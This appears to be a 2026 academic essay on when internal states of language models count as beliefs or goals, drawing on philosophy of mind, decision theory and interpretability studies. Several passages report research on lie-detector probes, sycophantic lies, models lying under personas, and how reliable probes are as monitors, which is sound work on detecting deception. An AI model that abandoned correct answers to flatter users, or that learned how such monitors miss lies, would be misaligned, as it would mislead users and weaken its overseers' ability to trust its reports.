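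Running only one of the tests isn't enough to place a state in the table. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) derived a direction for each belief by subtracting the original model's activations from the trained model's, averaged over 12 questionnaire items. Adding these directions to the original model shifted its questionnaire scores by up to 13.9 points in Llama-3.1-8B, 5.8 in Qwen3-8B and 7.5 in Gemma-4-E4B. This tests downstream effects only on questionnaire answers, which a goal of sounding like someone with the belief could also shift. The corresponding upstream test would be to put evidence against the belief in the prompt and measure whether the activations move back.

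The study also divided the weight changes made by training into a component common to all six beliefs, a component that separated negative beliefs from positive ones, and a remainder specific to each belief. Without this division, a general push towards gloomy answers could be mistaken for a particular belief.

### States that describe and direct at once

Ruth Millikan argued in 1995 that the simplest representations both describe the world and direct action. She called them pushmi-pullyu representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. A honeybee's dance indicates where the nectar is and also sends other bees there. The bees respond without first forming a belief about the nectar and combining it with a desire. On Millikan's view, separate beliefs and desires came later, in animals that could store facts they had no immediate use for and combine them with different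 aims.

A state in a language model that registered a request as harmful and directly triggered a refusal would resemble the dance. An upstream test would show that the state follows the facts about the request, and a downstream test would show that it drives one particular action. But the state would describe one thing ("this request is harmful") and direct another ("refuse"), so a researcher who tests for only one proposition could miss the other. She could also test whether the model can use the state for something else, such as answering a question about whether the request was harmful. If it can't, the state lacks the flexibility of a belief.

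A state that is both a belief and a desire is usually called a "besire", and in the simplest version the belief and the desire have the same content, *p*. Smith called the idea "just plain incoherent", because a belief that *p* lapses when the subject perceives that not *p*, while a desire that *p* endures, and one state cannot do both. Frost notes that Smith's desire also tends to produce action, and that nothing in his definition stops a state from lapsing like a belief while producing action like a desire. Such a state would mostly produce action that keeps things as they are. For example, it would lead the model to keep a closed bridge closed, then lapse once the bridge had clearly reopened.

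Law defends besires on the normative reading. If someone offers you a vast sum to believe that pixies are marching along the wall, and you manage it, you have a reason based on evidence to drop the belief and a practical reason to keep it. These are different kinds of reason, so one state can be subject to both without contradiction. The example shows that besires are coherent, but it is not a case of one, since the belief about pixies need not motivate anything.

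Causal direction alone does not separate beliefs from goals either. J. David Velleman suggested that beliefs are caused by what they represent, whereas choices cause what they represent. Frost's counterexamples include the belief that a relationship isn't working, which can help to end the relationship. An AI agent might likewise predict that a client will reject its proposal, write the proposal defensively, and so cause the rejection. A researcher can distinguish this prediction from a goal by preventing the defensive writing from affecting the outcome. If someone else rewrites the proposal and the client seems pleased, a prediction of rejection should fade, whereas a goal of being rejected should lead the agent to try another way to get rejected.

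Evidence can also change goals. A saboteur may abandon a plan to destroy a bridge after learning that ambulances use it. This evidence concerns the harm the outcome would cause, not whether the bridge is still standing. An upstream test must therefore vary evidence about whether *p* is true separately from evidence about whether *p* is worth bringing about. A researcher who gives the model a news report that changes both could easily mistake a revisable goal for a belief.

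### Preferences as expectations

Some neuroscientists doubt that the brain has separate states for following the world and for changing it. According to predictive processing, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and works to reduce the error. It can do this by changing the prediction, which is perception, or by acting until the input matches. Karl Friston's version, active inference, treats wanting an outcome as a strong prior expectation of it, held before the current evidence arrives. On this account, to raise an arm, the brain predicts the sensations of a raised arm and gives less weight to the evidence that the arm is hanging down. Reflexes then move the arm until the error is gone.

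The theory scores a plan partly by the average value of ln *P*(*o*) over the outcomes it may lead to, where *P*(*o*) is the prior expectation of outcome *o*. Suppose an animal's prior expectation is 0.9 for being warm and 0.1 for being cold. If it stays in the shade, it has a 20 per cent chance of being warm, and if it walks into the sun it has an 80 per cent chance. Staying scores 0.2 × ln 0.9 + 0.8 × ln 0.1, or about −1.86. Walking scores about −0.54, so the animal walks. (The full theory also rewards plans that yield information.)

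An old objection to predictive processing is that an animal that only wanted to avoid surprises would find a dark room and stay there. Friston and others replied that animals like us don't expect to spend their lives in dark rooms, so staying in one would be surprising. Critics object that this kind of reply lets a theorist explain any behaviour by adding an expectation of it. Daniel Yon, Cecilia Heyes and Clare Press, in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (2020), argued that such theories leave central features of cognition and behaviour unexplained. Andy Clark, in *Beyond Desire?* (2020), defended predictive processing and argued that it leaves room for ordinary talk of desires and reasons.

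The animal example suggests that the distinction is still present in the mathematics. The animal has two probabilities for being warm in the shade, 0.9 and 0.2. The 0.2 has to change when clouds arrive or the wind drops. The 0.9 has to stay fixed, because if the cold lowered it, the animal would stop looking for warmth when it needed it. Both numbers are expectations in format, but they respond to different things and have different effects, and an upstream test could separate them. Finding that a language model codes its goals as predictions would therefore not show that its goals are beliefs.

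### Lewis's argument against desire as belief

David Lewis held the Humean view that "we are moved entirely by desire". In *Desire as belief* (1988), he used decision theory to attack an opposing view, that a rational agent desires something exactly as much as she believes it would be good. If this view were right, a single state could serve as both a belief and a desire.

Let *A* be the proposition that the bridge reopens, and let *A*° be the proposition that its reopening would be good. *P* measures the agent's degree of belief and *V* her degree of desire, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The subscript in *V*ₐ marks her desires after she has learned that *A* is true. The simpler version that Lewis published in 1996 runs as follows:

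1. *V*(*A*) = *P*(*A*°). This is the thesis under attack, which Lewis called Desire as Belief.
2. *V*ₐ(*A*) = *V*(*A*). Learning that *A* is true doesn't change how desirable it is. This premise is called Invariance.
3. *V*ₐ(*A*) = *P*(*A*° | *A*). The thesis must still hold after the agent learns *A* and updates her beliefs by the standard rule.
4. So *P*(*A*° | *A*) = *P*(*A*°). Whether the bridge reopens must be no guide to whether its reopening would be good.

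A rational agent could satisfy the fourth line for a while, but ordinary learning will break it. Suppose she starts with equal confidence in each of four possibilities, then learns that either the bridge will reopen or its reopening would be good, or both:

| Possibility | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| It reopens, and that would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| It reopens, and that would not be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
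| It stays closed, but reopening would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| It stays closed, and reopening would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |

At first, her confidence that reopening would be good is 1/2, whether or not she assumes that the bridge reopens. Afterwards it is 2/3 overall but still 1/2 if she assumes that the bridge reopens. The fourth line is now false, so she can't satisfy all the premises. Lewis concluded that the thesis was at fault.

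Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, reply that the problem comes from learning something that mixes fact and value. If an agent's beliefs about what happens are independent of her beliefs about what is good, and she learns only facts, the thesis and Invariance can both hold indefinitely. Bradley and List see no reason to accept Invariance if the two sets of beliefs are correlated, because news about what will happen is then also news about what is good. Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, also doubts that every piece of information an agent might update on is something she could coherently learn. He is less convinced that causal decision theory, which values an act by what it would bring about, avoids the problem, and shows that versions of the argument can be made under several formulations of that theory.

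Other critics change what "good" means in the argument. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, let the proposition *A*° vary with the agent's state of mind, so that the equation stays true as her beliefs change. Lewis thought this too easy, because *A*° would no longer mean that *A* is objectively good. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, argues that the thesis makes belief in *A*° equivalent to belief that something good happens given *A*. Learning *A* then makes no difference to belief in *A*°, and the fourth line can never fail. This requires a proposition whose probability always equals a conditional probability. Lewis had argued in the 1970s that there are no such propositions, though Campbell considers those results controversial.

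Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposes instead that rational desire matches expected goodness, a view that both Humeans and their opponents can accept. But Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, proves that even this version can satisfy three other reasonable conditions only in trivial cases.

The attack on Invariance matters most for measuring goals. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) points out that Lewis used Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which desirability measures how welcome a piece of news would be. Expected news is worth little, so the desirability of *A* approaches that of no news as *A* becomes certain. Suppose an agent always regards an open bridge as 10 units better than a closed one, and no news has a value of zero. If *A* is the bridge reopening, its desirability is 10 × (1 − *P*(*A*)), which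 is 8 when the agent gives *A* a probability of 0.2 and 1 when the probability is 0.9.

A variable that encoded this quantity in a model would fall steadily as evidence of reopening came in. A researcher who ran only the upstream test on bulletins would probably label it a belief that the bridge will stay closed. The difference in desirability between an open and a closed bridge stays at 10 throughout, which makes it a better candidate for a goal-like state. The researcher could find it by varying how likely each outcome is and comparing what the model would give up for each.

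Hájek and Pettit report that Lewis intended his argument to cover ["states that occupy a double role, being at once beliefs and desires"]. If its premises hold, the argument rules out a perfect match between degrees of desire and degrees of belief in a fixed proposition about goodness, in an agent who always updates by the standard rule. The bee's dance involves no such match because it is about nectar, not goodness. A state in a language model that updates its beliefs imperfectly could also be both a belief and a desire without contradicting any theorem. And as Williams notes, decision theory doesn't specify which states play the roles of credence and value, so the same layer, or even the same kind of vector, could serve as both.

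The argument suggests an experiment in which a researcher measures how good a model judges an outcome to be and how strongly it chooses that outcome. She then gives the model information that should raise the judgement without making news of the outcome any more welcome. If the choices did not change with the judgement, a single state could not be producing both in the way the thesis requires. If they changed together, she would still need to intervene on the judgement alone, because two separate states can respond to the same information.

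## When an internal state counts as a belief

The upstream and downstream tests deal with one proposition at a time. A variable that tracks bulletins about a single bridge and sends lorries round it might be a belief, or it might be a switch that works only for that bridge. To find out what a model believes about matters she hasn't tested, a researcher needs a state that marks propositions in general as true or false. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set four requirements for such a state: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each requirement to some degree, and they think that the better it meets them, the more helpful it is to treat the state as belief-like.

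### The four requirements

*Accuracy* means that a probe reading the state mostly gives the right answer about facts the model should have learned. True beliefs would help explain how language models succeed at many tasks. If the model performed well even though the state was usually wrong, something else would have to explain its success, and calling the state a belief would add nothing to that explanation.

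Accuracy is not enough to show that such a probe has found a belief, because researchers can train and test it only on settled facts, where many other properties coincide with truth. For example, most true statements about capital cities are also easy to verify online. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes for accuracy alone, on statements such as "Penguins can fly", and the probes scored well. Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that none of the statements contained a negation. When they added sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60, about as good as guessing.

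*Coherence* means the readings are consistent with one another. If a probe indicates that the model strongly believes Paris is in France, it should also indicate strong disbelief in "Paris is not in France". It should give the same reading for "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", and it should work on combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Theories of rational belief require this consistency. It also matters in practice, because if the readings changed with the wording, nobody could say what the model believed.

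In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues trained probes for coherence alone, without labels. Their method assigns one probability to a statement and another to its negation. Training pushes the two to add up to 1 and discourages the uninformative answer of 0.5 for both. Herrmann and Levinstein argued that the property "most Westerners believe this" meets these conditions as easily as truth does, since people who accept a statement usually reject its negation. A probe trained this way could therefore track what people widely believe instead of what is true. Herrmann and Levinstein did not observe a probe doing this, but their experiments showed that the method was unreliable on negated sentences.

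*Uniformity* means that the same state can be read in the same way for geography, arithmetic and every other subject. Without it, researchers could not read a model's beliefs on questions whose answers they don't know, which are the ones that interest them most. Herrmann and Levinstein call this a pragmatic requirement. A model that represented truth differently in each subject might have beliefs in some sense, but it would have no single representation of truth. Better tools could also make a more complicated pattern count as uniform. Uniformity is not enough by itself, because a direction that recorded sentence length could also be read the same way in every subject.

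*Use* means that the model relies on the state, in the way appropriate to a belief, when it produces its output. The requirement comes from the ordinary idea that beliefs guide action. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark tested it in 2023 by altering activations so that a true statement resembled a false one, then checking whether the model's verdict changed. A state that merely made the word "False" more likely would also pass that test, so a state must meet the other requirements too before it counts as a belief. Testing use more broadly is hard because researchers seldom know what a model is trying to do, and an honest model would behave very differently from a deceptive one even though both would do better with true beliefs.

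### Charity and circularity

Accuracy depends most openly on the idea of belief, since it requires right answers where the model should have true beliefs. Philosophers who study how to interpret an unfamiliar speaker make a similar assumption, called the principle of charity. Donald Davidson held that an interpreter must begin by treating the speaker as a "believer of truths". The interpreter first assumes the speaker is right about easy matters, such as whether it is raining, and can later find the speaker mistaken about harder ones, such as monetary policy. David Lewis thought the interpreter should also attribute "those errors which we think we would have made" given the same evidence and training.

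Lewis's version requires reasonable beliefs, while Davidson's requires true ones. Herrmann and Levinstein chose truth because it is easier to test and better explains success. For a model trained on ordinary text, the choice makes little difference for settled facts. It matters more for a model trained on invented documents, such as the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that was taught about an Oxford study this way. If some of those documents were false, a state that marked their contents as true would score lower on accuracy, but Lewis would expect the model to make that mistake. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that reasonableness may be the better standard for models trained on specially made data.

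The assumption becomes circular if a researcher picks out a state because it is accurate and then reports that the model's beliefs are mostly true. If the researcher uses accuracy only to rule out candidates, the test can give a negative result. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained four kinds of probe on statements about animals, using Llama-3.1-8B and a copy of it with random weights. Each probe was scored by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. All four probes scored 1.0 on the trained model and between 0.50 and 0.58 on the random copy.

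Testing an internal state for coherence or uniformity does not presuppose that the model believes anything. The rules of coherence come from theories of belief, but a supposition or a well-planned novel can follow them too, so a coherence test can't distinguish believing from supposing. Testing for use carries a greater risk of circularity, because the behavior appropriate to a belief depends on the goal it combines with. A researcher should therefore decide beforehand which tasks the state ought to affect and how.

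*Functional Emotion Without Character* applies the same four requirements to representations of emotion. It finds the strongest evidence for use and partial support for coherence, but no analogue of accuracy, because no fact makes such a representation correct in the way that facts make a belief correct. Accuracy is therefore the requirement that best separates belief-like states from drive-like ones. A goal of closing the bridge might be uniform and in constant use, yet it would fail a test of accuracy once the bridge reopened.

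### Truth probes in 2025 and 2026

Whether probes fail on negated sentences depends on the model. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements in six topics and tested them on the negations, counting any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. The probes failed in all six topics on Llama-2-7B, succeeded in four on Llama-3.1-8B, and succeeded in all six on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The threshold is lenient, but the results clearly improve in more capable models.

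How well a probe identified true sentences also depended on its layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France". The probes were almost perfect from layer 4. But on negated sentences, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, so they got nearly every sentence backwards. They may have been detecting whether the city and the country belong together. Such a probe would call the true sentence "The city of Paris is not in Australia" false, because Paris and Australia don't belong together. Probes from the middle layers worked on both kinds of sentence.

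For simple facts, a single direction can now work very well. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted one on Qwen3-32B, then used it unchanged on 15 fine-tuned models. Its AUROC on new statements was between 0.94 and 1.00. But at a 1 per cent false-positive rate, the median detection rate was only 50 per cent, which would matter to anyone using it as a monitor.

Probes still generalise poorly to harder questions. Poulis and colleagues tested sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on these, while one trained on lists of five scored 0.82, so the information was present but in a different form. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact also turned the probe's direction almost at right angles to the original. The models were small, with 2 to 9 billion weights, so larger ones may be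 more uniform.

A direction can track truth across many kinds of statement without being the one the model uses. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on one kind of truth, such as definitions or facts about fictional worlds, usually worked on the others. The probes failed on sycophantic lies, where the model abandons its own answer to agree with a user who claims to be an expert. Training on every kind of example produced a general direction that worked for all of them. But steering Llama-3.1-8B along this direction slightly reduced the model's preference for correct answers over incorrect ones, while steering along directions specific to one kind of truth slightly increased it on average. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a blend that is useful for detecting truthfulness but that the model itself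 doesn't use. However, the steering test covered only factual questions, and the general direction also contained information about sycophancy.

Some probes respond to properties that merely correlate with truth. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) built three sets of examples in which truth conflicted with another property. In one, the model had to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The wrong answer, 11, was in square brackets and the right answer, 13, was in round ones, so a probe that detected obedience to instructions would favour the wrong answer. In another set, truth conflicted with the more likely answer, and in the third, with what a character privately believed. Each of eight earlier probes failed at least one test. A new probe, trained on elementary facts and on answers that conflicted with instructions, passed all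 three. Careful training data can therefore remove the correlations that researchers think of, but others may remain.

*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) examines how a probe's reading changes after the model's first answer. Tran trained a probe to detect correct answers by Qwen2.5-7B, froze it, and then had the user repeat the question. In 81 cases, covering 80 distinct questions, the model kept a wrong answer. The probe's reading rose on 79 of those questions, although the answers were still wrong. It also rose when a user supplied the right answer and the model adopted it. Tran concludes that on this model the probe tracks how firmly an answer persists. Results from Llama-3-8B gave some support, but the pattern did not replicate on new questions for four other models.

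This result is a problem for the claim that the probe detects truth. It is less clearly a problem for the claim that the probe detects belief, since people can hold false beliefs firmly. But the reading rose when the model had received no new evidence, which counts against a belief-like state. The model's other signs of confidence also disagreed with the probe and with each other. The model's stated confidence fell as the conversation went on, while the probability it assigned to the words of its own answer often rose. Tran argues that these measures can't all be estimates of a single confidence.

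### Attributed beliefs and reality

A model that reads a story needs to separate what a character believes from what is true in the story. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, looked for the parts of the computation that do this. Their basic text was "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The model then had to complete "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is". They randomised the order of the two statements so that a model could not succeed by repeating the last colour.

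Steele and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find a small subspace (a set of directions) through which they could control a model's answer about Anna's belief. Copying this subspace from a run with a different colour changed the answer to that colour. It also changed the answer about the real colour, which suggests that the models do not store the two colours in separate places. In Qwen2.5-14B, the copied subspace moved the answer about reality 95 per cent as much as it moved the answer about Anna, and in Mistral-7B it did so 89 per cent as much. In OLMo-2-7B, the figure was 89 per cent from belief to reality and 85 per cent from reality to belief. The subspace, which Steele and colleagues call a value slot, held a colour but did not control whose colour it was.

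The model used the same slot for beliefs stated in the text and beliefs it had to infer. For an inferred belief, the story said only which painter the character had seen, and the model had to work out her belief about the colour. In the base models, a subspace trained on one kind of belief largely controlled the other. But the colour reached the slot differently for each kind. When the team changed which painter the character had seen, the inferred belief changed in about 99 per cent of cases, while a stated belief almost never changed.

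The difference between belief and reality appeared at the last word of the question. There the team copied in a small subspace of the activation from another text, which described someone's belief about a different object of a different colour. In every case, the model switched from answering with the cup's real colour to answering with the colour Anna believed it was. It did not give the colour from the other text, so the subspace did not carry a colour. A matching subspace from texts about reality did the reverse. Steele and colleagues call these subspaces routers, because they select which view the answer comes from. Swapping the two routers had at most 28 per cent of the normal effect, so they are not two settings of a single mechanism.

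Sutter and colleagues showed that such searches can find variables that are not there, so Steele and colleagues took precautions. They allowed only linear maps, compared every effect with that of a random subspace, and deleted the routers from ordinary runs. In OLMo-2-7B, deleting the belief router cut correct answers about Anna's belief from 96 per cent to none, while deleting random directions or the wrong router made almost no difference. The carry variable in Llama 3.1 8B had failed this kind of test. Another of Steele and colleagues' checks failed on the Qwen models, apparently because the copied activations were slightly unusual for the model. All the texts also came from a few simple templates.

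In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a linear probe on the colour word perfectly distinguished whether the word came from the clause about belief or the one about reality. But the slot that controlled the answer did not depend on this information, so a probe alone would have been misleading.

The study could have found two stores, or one switch with two settings, so its method did not presuppose the division it found. The result supports a separation between what someone believes and whose view it is. It is much weaker evidence about the model's own beliefs, because "In reality the cup is red" is part of the text the model is given, and the model could report the story's reality without believing anything about a cup. Steele and colleagues take no position on whether these states meet Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements. A more direct test would be to tell the model that Anna believes the Eiffel Tower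 is in Rome, leave out the truth, and ask where the tower is. The case that the model has a belief of its own would be stronger if the reality router then selected what the model had learned in training, and the model relied on the same information to plan a trip.

### One number behind sixteen answers

Economists can measure a person's degree of belief by offering bets. Herrmann and Levinstein doubted that this would work for language models, which can't collect their winnings and may not care about money. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), Smolin and Wilder put the payoffs in the instructions instead. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains: patients who might have kidney disease, games of Werewolf in which a player might be a werewolf, and social-science experiments whose results the models had to predict.

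Each case came with 16 separate questions. Three asked how likely something was, for example that the patient had kidney disease. One asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve stated a rule for deciding, in three forms with four versions each. A bet that wins *r* points if the patient is ill and loses 1 point otherwise is worth taking when *rp* − (1 − *p*) is positive, where *p* is the probability of illness. This means that *p* must be above 1/(*r* + 1). The other two forms set the same threshold directly or through the cost of missing an ill patient:

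| Stated threshold | Bet wins / loses | Cost of a missed case, relative to a false alarm | Choice if the degree of belief is 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 2 / 1 | 2 times | No |
| 20% | 4 / 1 | 4 times | No |
| 10% | 9 / 1 | 9 times | Yes |
| 5% | 19 / 1 | 19 times | Yes |

Smolin and Wilder then tried to explain all 16 answers to a case with one hidden number, *z*, between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no question *j*, they assumed

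ln[*P*(yes) / *P*(no)] = *αⱼ* + *βⱼ* ln[*z* / (1 − *z*)], with *βⱼ* > 0.

The chance of a "yes" can only rise as *z* rises. This restriction matters because a single real number can encode any behaviour if the functions that decode it are flexible enough, much as any algorithm can be found in a network if the map is unrestricted. For the probability question, the average answer had to equal *z*.

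They fitted the formula on some cases and tested it on others. For each new case, they estimated *z* from the three answers about likelihood and predicted the thirteen decisions, or did the reverse. They measured success by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions ranked correctly. Guessing scores 0.5. Capable models scored about 0.8 to 0.95, and weaker models scored much lower.

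On its own, this would show only that something, perhaps how ill the patient sounds, puts the cases in a consistent order. The stated payoffs give *z* more meaning by fixing where on the scale each decision should change. In a stricter test, Smolin and Wilder put the stated thresholds into the formula, fitted it on two of the three forms, and predicted choices in the third. They also predicted choices in a domain left out of the fitting. Both sets of predictions were good for the most capable models and considerably worse for the others. Some weaker models accepted bets only at better odds than they accepted in the other forms, even though the payoffs matched.

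The test could have failed in several ways. A model's bets might have been unrelated to the probabilities it gave, or its choices might have stayed the same when the payoffs changed. A second hidden number or more flexible curves might have predicted the answers better, but Smolin and Wilder tried each and detected no improvement. The researcher who explained 200 flight bookings chose each belief after seeing the booking, so his explanation could not have failed.

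The method does not assume that the model's beliefs are mostly true. A model that was consistently wrong about kidney disease could still score well, so the study tests coherence and use more than accuracy. The method does assume that the model roughly follows the stated payoffs, which stand in for a goal. Without them, a researcher could explain the same choice by a higher degree of belief and a weaker desire, as the section on goals describes. The study also does not show where *z* is. Every question included an instruction to reason in writing first, so a model might have written down an estimate and compared it with the threshold. A next step would be to look for a variable in the activations that matches *z* and changes all the decisions when altered.

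Tran's four measures disagreed with one another. In Smolin and Wilder's strongest models, the stated probability alone achieved over 90 per cent of the full estimate's predictive success. These results do not contradict each other, because the studies used different models and tasks, and Tran looked at how confidence changes during a conversation.

### Who holds the belief

"The model believes it" could refer to the trained weights, to a single conversation, or to a character that the model plays. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, consider which of these, if any, we should identify as a mind. They regard three candidates as strongest: a single running instance, a persona within one instance, and a persona that belongs to the model across instances. For beliefs, these candidates and the model as a whole lead to different expectations:

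| The belief belongs to | New conversation, same persona | Same conversation, new persona |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Stays | Stays |
| A persona of the model | Stays | May change |
| A single conversation | May change | Stays |
| A persona within one conversation | May change | May change |

Smolin and Wilder examined whether an apparent belief belongs to the model or to a single run. They had two models reason about each case five separate times, and asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in a model's answers to a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Answers given after one piece of reasoning still helped to predict decisions made after another, but usually less well than decisions made after the same one. Some of what looks like belief is therefore common to the model's runs, and some forms during a single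 run. The experiment did not vary the persona.

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate factual from non-factual answers. They included examples in which the model had been told to answer everything backwards, so that the probe would not simply track which answer the model had been told to give. They then replayed a conversation in which an assistant talks about the power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. The probe's readings on questions about chakras reversed, while those on general science stayed roughly the same. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, the readings swung back and forth with the side the model was playing. They changed much less after an openly fictional story.

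Lampinen and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was playing roles and had not changed what it believed. The swings are evidence against a belief held throughout the conversation, but they are equally consistent with a persona's belief and with pretence. The earlier test for suppositions could help distinguish the two, because a pretence should end when the model is given a new task, while a persona's belief should guide the model for as long as the persona lasts. The probe read activations after the answer was already in the text, so the study can't show whether the state it read helped produce that answer.

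von Klinski and colleagues settled the question for their purposes by stipulation. They define a model's "default belief" as what its ordinary assistant persona says consistently when it has no incentive to lie. A model playing a flat-earther therefore lies when it says the Earth is flat, even though it is faithful to its role. They chose this definition for safety reasons, since a user hears the same falsehood either way. Many of the earlier probes failed to separate true answers from false ones under such personas, but the new probe did much better. Information about the default belief thus seems to remain in the activations while another persona is speaking, though this doesn't show that the persona uses it.

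A model may also have no belief until someone asks. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) discusses a guessing game in which a model is supposed to have a secret in mind. Researchers had asked the model about its secret partway through and treated the answer as a belief it already held. The paper objects that the answer shows only what the model favours at that moment, so a different answer later need not mean that a belief has changed. To check, a researcher could save the run just before the question, read the candidate state, and continue the run many times with different questions. If the saved reading predicted the answers in every continuation, and changing the state changed those answers together, the model would have had the state before anyone asked.

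## When an internal state counts as a goal

Smolin and Wilder could infer a model's degree of belief from its choices because their instructions stated the payoffs. Without stated payoffs, an observer has to infer both the belief and the goal from the same choices, and many combinations of the two would produce the same behaviour. Activations might show which combination is right, but a researcher first has to know which of the model's internal states would count as its goal. A system that moves to a square on a map may have one state that records where the square is and another that records which move leads closer to it, but a system could have both states without moving towards the square.

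### One choice, many explanations

A woman is deciding whether to take an umbrella to work. Having it with her would gain her *a* if it rains and cost her *b* in inconvenience if it stays dry. If she gives rain a probability of *p*, taking the umbrella is worth

*pa* − (1 − *p*)*b*

more than leaving it at home, and she should take it if this is positive. Even an observer who somehow knew that the total was exactly 1.5 could not tell what she believed or how much she minded getting wet:

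| Probability of rain | Gain if it rains | Cost if it stays dry | Value of taking the umbrella |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 0.625 | 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 |

She may have no idea whether it will rain, she may expect a dry day but hate getting wet, or she may expect rain and not mind it much. Only the products *pa* and (1 − *p*)*b* affect the total, so any probability *p* between 0 and 1 will fit if the gain *a* and the cost *b* change to match.

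The observer could offer her a choice between a bet that pays a prize if it rains and one that pays the same prize if it doesn't. If the prize is worth the same to her in any weather, she will have no preference when *p* is 0.5 and will bet on a dry day when *p* is 0.2. But she could also have no preference when *p* is 0.2, if everything matters 2.5 times as much to her when it rains and only 0.625 times as much when it is dry. A prize with a basic value of 1 is then worth 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5 if she bets on rain and 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5 if she bets against it. More bets would not help the observer distinguish these two cases, because the same two factors would apply to every prize.

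### What the representation theorems assume

Representation theorems give conditions under which a probability function and a utility function (a measure of how much someone wants each outcome) reproduce all of a person's preferences. Leonard Savage proved the best-known one in 1954. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains that his theorem concerns preferences among acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. If someone's preferences satisfy his axioms, exactly one probability function represents her beliefs, and her utility function is unique apart from the choice of a zero and a unit.

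The theorem gets a unique answer to the umbrella problem by limiting the kinds of explanation allowed. One of its axioms, State Neutrality, requires a person to rank outcomes the same way in every state. The woman to whom everything matters more in the rain satisfies this axiom, because multiplying all the values by 2.5 doesn't change their order. The theorem excludes this explanation of her choices only because it assigns each outcome the same utility in all weather, and none of her choices could confirm that assumption.

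State Neutrality is also plausible only for detailed outcomes. Lemonade is better on a hot day than on a cold one, so the outcome has to be "drinking lemonade in hot weather". But the theorem requires preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including one that pairs "drinking lemonade in hot weather" with cold weather. Under another axiom, the Sure Thing Principle, a person comparing two acts should ignore any state in which both have the same outcome. This is reasonable only if she thinks her choice has no effect on which state is actual. An observer therefore has to know some of her beliefs before using the theorem to discover her beliefs, which is mildly circular.

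Richard Jeffrey's theory avoids the impossible acts by using preferences among propositions, but the same preferences can fit two probability functions that disagree about which of two propositions is more likely. Suppose someone thinks sun and rain are equally likely, and assigns news of sun a desirability of 1 and news of rain a desirability of −1. Multiplying each probability by 1 + *D*/2, where *D* is the possibility's original desirability, and dividing each desirability by the same factor gives sun a probability of 0.75 and a desirability of about 0.67, and rain a probability of 0.25 and a desirability of −2. Her ranking of propositions stays the same, but she now expects sun and dreads rain. The philosopher James Joyce points out that adding conditions on which propositions she considers more likely can leave only one probability function that fits. The evidence for those comparisons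 would have to come from something other than her preferences.

Even if the theorem gives a unique answer, that answer might poorly describe what is in someone's head. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, observe that one can represent a cash machine as a human bank teller with a tireless work ethic. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes acquires Moriarty's beliefs and desires but keeps his own preferences. The theorem would still assign him his old beliefs. One reply is that expected utility is the best explanation of preferences that fit it. This is a reasonable argument about someone whose preferences do fit, but Meacham and Weisberg cite many experiments in which people's preferences don't.

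### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could infer about a person who may be irrational. They describe her behaviour as a policy, which specifies an action for every situation. A reward function gives each action in each situation a number, and a planner is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The person's planner includes her skill at getting what she wants and all her biases. The observer knows the whole policy and tries to recover the planner and reward function that produced it.

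Any reward function will fit if the planner is strange enough. Suppose the woman takes her umbrella on cloudy mornings and leaves it at home on clear ones. At least three explanations fit perfectly:

| Planner | Reward | What she would be like |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the action with the highest reward | 1 for taking the umbrella when it is cloudy or leaving it when it is clear, 0 for anything else | Rational |
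| Chooses the action with the lowest reward | The same numbers with minus signs | Anti-rational: always does what she least wants |
| Produces this policy whatever the reward is | 0 for everything | Indifferent: wants nothing |

Watching her for longer cannot help, because the observer already knows what she would do in every situation.

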